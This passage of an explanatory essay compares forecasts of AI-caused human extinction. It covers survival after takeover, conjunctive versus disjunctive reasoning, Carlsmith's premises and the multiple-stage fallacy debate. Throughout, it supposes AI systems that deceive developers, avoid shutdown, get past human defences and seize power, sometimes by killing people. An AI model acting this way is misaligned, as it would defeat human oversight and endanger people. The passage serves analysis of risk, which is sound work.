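The largest risk he sees is industrial expansion, which he gives a 15% chance of causing extinction. He adds 4% for AI systems that want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition. If neither happens, he sees a further 5% chance that the takeover itself causes extinction, because killing people might help the AI systems seize or keep power. A weaker AI system might kill more people during a takeover, because they would pose a greater threat to it. In the 75% of cases without extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die.

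Others have made similar concessions. In a discussion of the online essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, rather than 99%. The most worried participant in the follow-up study lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that people survive.

Greenblatt agrees with the tournament's skeptics that some people would probably survive. The skeptics expect this because killing everyone would take too many resources, whereas Greenblatt expects it because sparing people would take so few. If he is right, survival would depend on the AI system's goals, and living on a remote island would hardly matter.

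His 25% figure is also conditional on a takeover. Someone who accepts it but thinks a takeover has a 1% chance should put extinction by this route at 0.25%, which is within the range of the skeptics' forecasts. With a 40% chance of takeover, the result is 10%.

### How much of the gap the last hurdle explains

If the groups disagreed mainly about whether anyone would survive, their forecasts should be similar for mass death and very different for extinction. The follow-up study allows a rough test. The skeptics' median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1%, while the concerned group's was 32%, or 32 times as high. For existential catastrophe, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, a ratio of about 167. The groups therefore already differ 32-fold on mass death, and the step from there to existential catastrophe widens the gap roughly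 fivefold.

Swapping the groups' views on the last step also shows this. The skeptics' forecast for existential catastrophe is 12% of their forecast for mass death, while the concerned group's is about 63%. If the skeptics adopted the concerned group's 63%, their forecast for existential catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.6%. If the concerned group adopted the skeptics' 12%, their forecast would fall sharply, from 20% to about 4%, but would still be 32 times the skeptics' 0.12%.

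The same calculation can be done with two other sets of medians. One comes from the tournament, where experts and superforecasters were already closer together. The other comes from the follow-up study's survey of long-term outcomes and requires adding up the medians for separate kinds of extinction. The last column divides the gaps on a logarithmic scale because they multiply.

| Forecasts for 2100 | Gap on mass death | Gap on the final outcome | Widening | Last hurdle's share of the gap |
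|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament (10% dead; extinction) | 5.6-fold | 7.9-fold | 1.4-fold | 16% |
| Follow-up, main questions (60% dead; existential catastrophe) | 32-fold | 167-fold | 5-fold | 32% |
| Follow-up, long-term survey (half the population lost; extinction) | 19-fold | about 260-fold | 13-fold | 47% |

In every row, at least half of the disagreement arises before the last hurdle. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly conclude that the dispute is about more than whether a very small number of people would survive. But the share varies a lot, and the survey suggests that the last hurdle could explain nearly half of the disagreement.

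Like the tournament's ratios, these are only a rough guide, and adding medians makes them less reliable. The thresholds for mass death differ between the rows. Dividing one forecast by the other also doesn't give a true conditional probability, because people might die out slowly, without 60% of humanity first dying within five years.

Individual forecasts avoid some of these problems and show that the skeptics disagreed among themselves. Blake thought the death of 60% of humanity was about 15 times as likely as existential catastrophe, at 1.5% against 0.1%. Hank thought mass death was four or five times as likely as extinction. Dean gave 2.1% for mass death and 1.5% for the worse outcome, so the difficulty of getting from one to the other lowers the risk very little in that forecast. On the concerned side, Pascal thought killing over 60% of people was only about 20% more likely than killing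 over 99.99%.

The study also ranked questions by how much their answers might change each group's minds. Progress in lethal technologies by 2030 ranked second for the skeptics. It had no informative value for the median concerned participant, and that group's top questions were about economic growth and whether alignment researchers would become less worried. With 11 people in each group, the exact rankings are unreliable, but they fit the idea that the difficulty of killing everyone matters more to people who believe in it than to their opponents.

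For much smaller disasters, the usual pattern can even reverse, with superforecasters rating the risk higher than experts do. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%.

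## Many steps or many routes

People disagree about AI risk partly because they assume different default outcomes. Rosenberg and colleagues report that three skeptics in the follow-up study said their biggest disagreement with the concerned group was about how many steps extinction would take. One skeptic, Flint, wrote that extinction would require a complex chain of events, with some of the worst possible outcomes at every step.

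A concerned participant with the alias Teshi described two styles of reasoning. In "default-success" reasoning, people die out only if A, B, C and D all happen, so extinction is unlikely. In "default-failure" reasoning, people survive only if X, Y and Z all happen, so survival is unlikely. Extinction is conjunctive in the first style, because every step must happen, and disjunctive in the second, because any one failure is enough.

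### How the framing changes the number

Suppose AI must clear six independent hurdles to cause extinction. If it has a 50% chance of clearing each one, the probability of extinction is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If it has an 80% chance at each, the probability is 26%.

Suppose instead that six independent things must all go right for people to survive. If each has a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is 98.4%. If each has an 80% chance, it is 74%. These forecasts differ greatly from the first pair, although the individual steps have the same probabilities.

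Both calculations assume independence, which is unrealistic. An AI system clever enough to deceive its developers is probably also better than most at obtaining weapons and avoiding shutdown. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people build an AI system so capable that it has a 90% chance of clearing each of the six hurdles, and that otherwise they build one with a 10% chance at each.

The average chance of clearing each hurdle is then 18%, and multiplying six of these averages gives about 0.003%. But the true probability of clearing all six is 0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9 × 0.1⁶, or about 5.3%, which is more than 1,500 times higher.

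Simple multiplication goes wrong because a system that clears one hurdle is more likely to be the capable kind. Its chance of success is 18% at the first hurdle, 50% at the second if it clears the first, 82% at the third if it clears both, and about 90% at each later hurdle if it has cleared all the earlier ones.

Dependence between steps can also make extinction less likely. James, another skeptic in the study, compared people to an immune system and expected them to respond if an AI system did something bad. If a failed attack frightened governments into action, completing an early step would make the later ones harder.

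### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a well-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considered what might happen by 2070 and gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation | 65% |
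| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended and very harmful ways | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

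The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Small changes at each step could cause a revision of that size. If every probability were ten percentage points higher, with the last capped at 100%, the product would be about 13%, and if every one were ten points lower, it would be 1.6%. Few people could say with any confidence whether one of the 40% figures should be 50%.

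The last step concerns whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, not whether everyone dies, so an estimate for extinction would need a different last step. For example, multiplying the product of the first five steps (5.4%) by Greenblatt's 25% estimate of the chance that a takeover causes extinction gives about 1.4%. Carlsmith's 5%, like Ord's 10%, isn't directly comparable to the tournament's forecasts of extinction.

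### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each. By the following spring Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him a 74% chance.

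Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this forecast to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He thought that people who multiply stages tend to make three mistakes:

- They don't fully assume that the earlier stages have happened. Even people who know they should do this find it hard to imagine how much a run of surprises would change their minds.
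- They overlook other ways of reaching a stage, or of getting to the outcome without it.
- They avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look improbable.

The third mistake can seem like good practice. To match the prediction markets, a forecaster would have had to give Trump's last two stages probabilities of roughly 80% and 90%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the same idea, points out that these numbers would have sounded overconfident to anyone who knew how often people's 90% predictions fail.

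Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps and that he knew of only one likely route to success. He wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter who took part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting competition, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

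Another commenter suspected that Kaufman had made the first mistake anyway. If cryonics got through all the early steps, that would probably be because it had become a large and successful industry, which would improve its chances at the later steps.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid if they are realistic and every step is necessary. A skeptic who lists "AI gains control of nuclear weapons" as a step has left out pathogens and many other routes. The last step, that nobody survives, is harder to dismiss in this way because extinction requires it whatever the route. But its probability still has to be conditional on an AI system having got that far.

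### Many ways to fail

Nate Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put the chance that artificial general intelligence leads to ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90%. He argued that three things must all go right to avoid it: people need a deployment strategy that prevents global destruction, they need to solve the technical alignment problem, and the organizations involved need to be able to manage deployment safely.

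If these three were independent and equally likely, the chance of ruin would exceed 90% only if each had a probability below about 46%. They may well not be independent, since an organization careful enough to solve alignment is probably also more likely to deploy AI safely. That would raise the chance that all three go right, just as dependence raised the chance that AI would clear all six hurdles.

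MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a disjunctive argument about AI's abilities. AI that can do science and engineering might have many advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical ability, and any one of these might be enough for it to quickly outperform people.

Kaj Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), described several ways AI could become dangerous, such as one system improving very quickly or people gradually handing over power to many systems. He also argued that AI could cause a catastrophe without being powerful enough to take over the world. But he used "catastrophe" to mean something on the scale of ten million deaths, or roughly one person in 800. An argument that there are many routes to that outcome provides little evidence about extinction.

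Skeptics answer that people overestimate how likely detailed stories are. One version of this mistake is the conjunction fallacy, in which people sometimes judge that two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. "AI causes extinction with a virus that it bribed a laboratory to make" can't be more probable than "AI causes extinction", but it may feel more plausible because it is easier to picture.

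Several participants in the follow-up study had a similar worry. When the researchers asked for the skeptics' best arguments, Pascal, from the concerned group, wrote that a story about how a catastrophe *could* happen is a poor basis for a forecast. Stella pointed out that arguments with many steps, vague concepts and no direct evidence are often wrong. Blake compared the concerned group's scenarios to fears about the Y2K bug.

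This is a good reason to doubt any particular story. It doesn't show that the total probability of all routes is low, since the total includes routes nobody has described. However, someone who overestimates the probabilities of ten vivid stories and adds them up will overestimate the total too.

### A dispute over five stages

Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, made another argument that multiplies the probabilities of several stages in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The blogger listed five things that might prevent disaster from misaligned AI and gave each a probability, assuming that those above it in the list had failed.

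| What might prevent disaster | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% |
| A near miss persuades people to shut AI down | 60% |
| AI turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% |

The chance that all five stages fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%, which Bentham's Bulldog still considers an outrageous risk. Removing the last stage, the closest to the "extinction is hard" argument, would raise the figure only to 3.2%. Because that stage also covers disempowerment, it is easier for AI to get past than one that requires killing everyone.

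Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the review makes all three of the mistakes Yudkowsky describes. For example, some of its reasons for optimism about better alignment methods rely on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards desired behavior, but by that stage ordinary training of this kind is supposed to have already failed. If that failure cut the chance of finding better methods from 70% to 30%, the review's final figure would rise from 2.6% to about 6%.

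Harms also points out that the five stages leave out people misusing AI. Bentham's Bulldog gives that a separate probability of 8%, about three times the 2.6%, so most of the risk in these estimates comes from outside the chain.

To show how misleading stages can be, Harms imagines someone who divides the next century into years. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence each year, which might sound generous, it has a 63% chance of dying out within the century. A long list of stages can therefore make doom look likely as easily as unlikely.

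Harms then argues against the idea that a near miss would save people, using his own list of conditions. The AI would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, join together to stop it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He borrows a calculation from the review: five conditions with an 80% chance each would all hold only about a third of the time. But with a 90% chance each, they would all hold 59% of the time, almost exactly the 60% estimate he is attacking. His list shows that this estimate needs a defense, but not that it is too high.

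In a passage Harms quotes, Bentham's Bulldog says that the probabilities were explicitly conditional and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Harms would prefer two stages: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, it might turn out fine. Using two stages would leave less room for manipulation but make it harder to see what a forecast depends on.

Harms's criticism of the last stage is more relevant to extinction. The review suggests that AI might need to run experiments that people would notice. Harms replies that by this stage people have already failed to stop it, so it might not need to hide, and it would probably have money, human allies and access to laboratories. This is a fair point, because an estimate of how hard it would be to kill everyone should assume an AI system that has already got past people's other defenses, and such a system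 is likely to be much more capable than a typical one.

### Does complexity protect people?

In the follow-up study, Blake and Wesley discussed the same disagreement on a video call. Wesley, from the concerned group, compared humanity to someone driving a car with a stuck accelerator. The driver hasn't crashed yet, but steering gets harder as the car speeds up. Blake wouldn't be surprised by a crash, but thought predicting extinction by 2100 was like predicting a crash between mile markers 1 and 1.1.

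Blake argued that people differ in their political systems, bodies and reactions to disease and danger, and that this complexity would make extinction take longer. Even if a virus killed 99.9% of people, a few might survive for decades.

Blake's forecast of one in a thousand puzzled Wesley. Blake doubted that current safeguards were sufficient and didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for a vast number of possibilities that no one had thought of, and Blake said that might be fair. Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" and questioned why people should be fine in 99% of the outcomes nobody predicted. Wesley added that most random arrangements of the atoms in the universe would contain no living humans.

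That comparison is too pessimistic. Billions of people are already alive, and most unexpected events, such as recessions and revolutions, leave nearly all of them alive.

In another, more convincing example, Wesley imagines a much more intelligent alien species that arrives on Earth, finds oxygen poisonous and wants a different atmosphere. Humanity's variety would be little help, as in the tournament team's oxygen example. Complexity protects people while many different groups shape events and can respond to one another's mistakes, but it would protect them much less if one AI system could remake the planet for its own purposes.

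Wesley thought that this difference in starting assumptions explained most of the gap between their forecasts, and that most of their disagreements could not be settled by forecasting questions.

### Separating catastrophe from extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, provide a formula that settles part of the dispute. They count extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as existential outcomes. In words, their formula is:

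*Existential risk = (chance of a catastrophe × chance that it becomes existential) + chance of an existential outcome without a catastrophe*

This follows from the basic rules of probability and doesn't assume that anything is independent. It provides no estimates, and anyone using it must first define what counts as a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki also separate the three outcomes, so the formula can be applied to extinction alone:

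*Extinction risk = (chance of a catastrophe × chance that it kills everyone) + chance of extinction without a catastrophe*

If a catastrophe means a sudden wave of deaths, the last term covers slow extinction. Harms suggests, for example, that AI could offer people pleasures they prefer to sex and then wait for them to die out. Remote populations would still matter, since people who never encountered these pleasures would presumably keep having children.

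Disjunctive arguments mainly raise the estimated chance of a catastrophe. Suppose there are four independent routes to one, each with a 5% chance, and any catastrophe has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The extinction risk is 0.5% with one route, but with all four the chance of a catastrophe is about 18.5% and the extinction risk is about 1.9%. The extra routes nearly quadruple the extinction risk, but a catastrophe by any route still has only a 10% chance of killing everyone.

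The chance that a catastrophe kills everyone would depend on its cause. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a policy that prevents the more survivable catastrophes can leave the remaining ones deadlier on average, even as the total risk falls. Conversely, adding many survivable routes lowers the average chance that a catastrophe kills everyone, without making the worst routes any safer.

The last hurdle offers much less protection if the abilities that let AI cause a catastrophe also help it kill the survivors. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is still 18.5%, but a quarter of catastrophes involve AI so capable that it has a 90% chance of killing everyone. In the rest, the chance is only 2%. The extinction risk is then about 4.5%, and the most capable systems account for about 94% of it. Doubling the chance of a catastrophe involving those systems would nearly double the extinction risk, whereas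 adding routes to the other catastrophes would barely change it.
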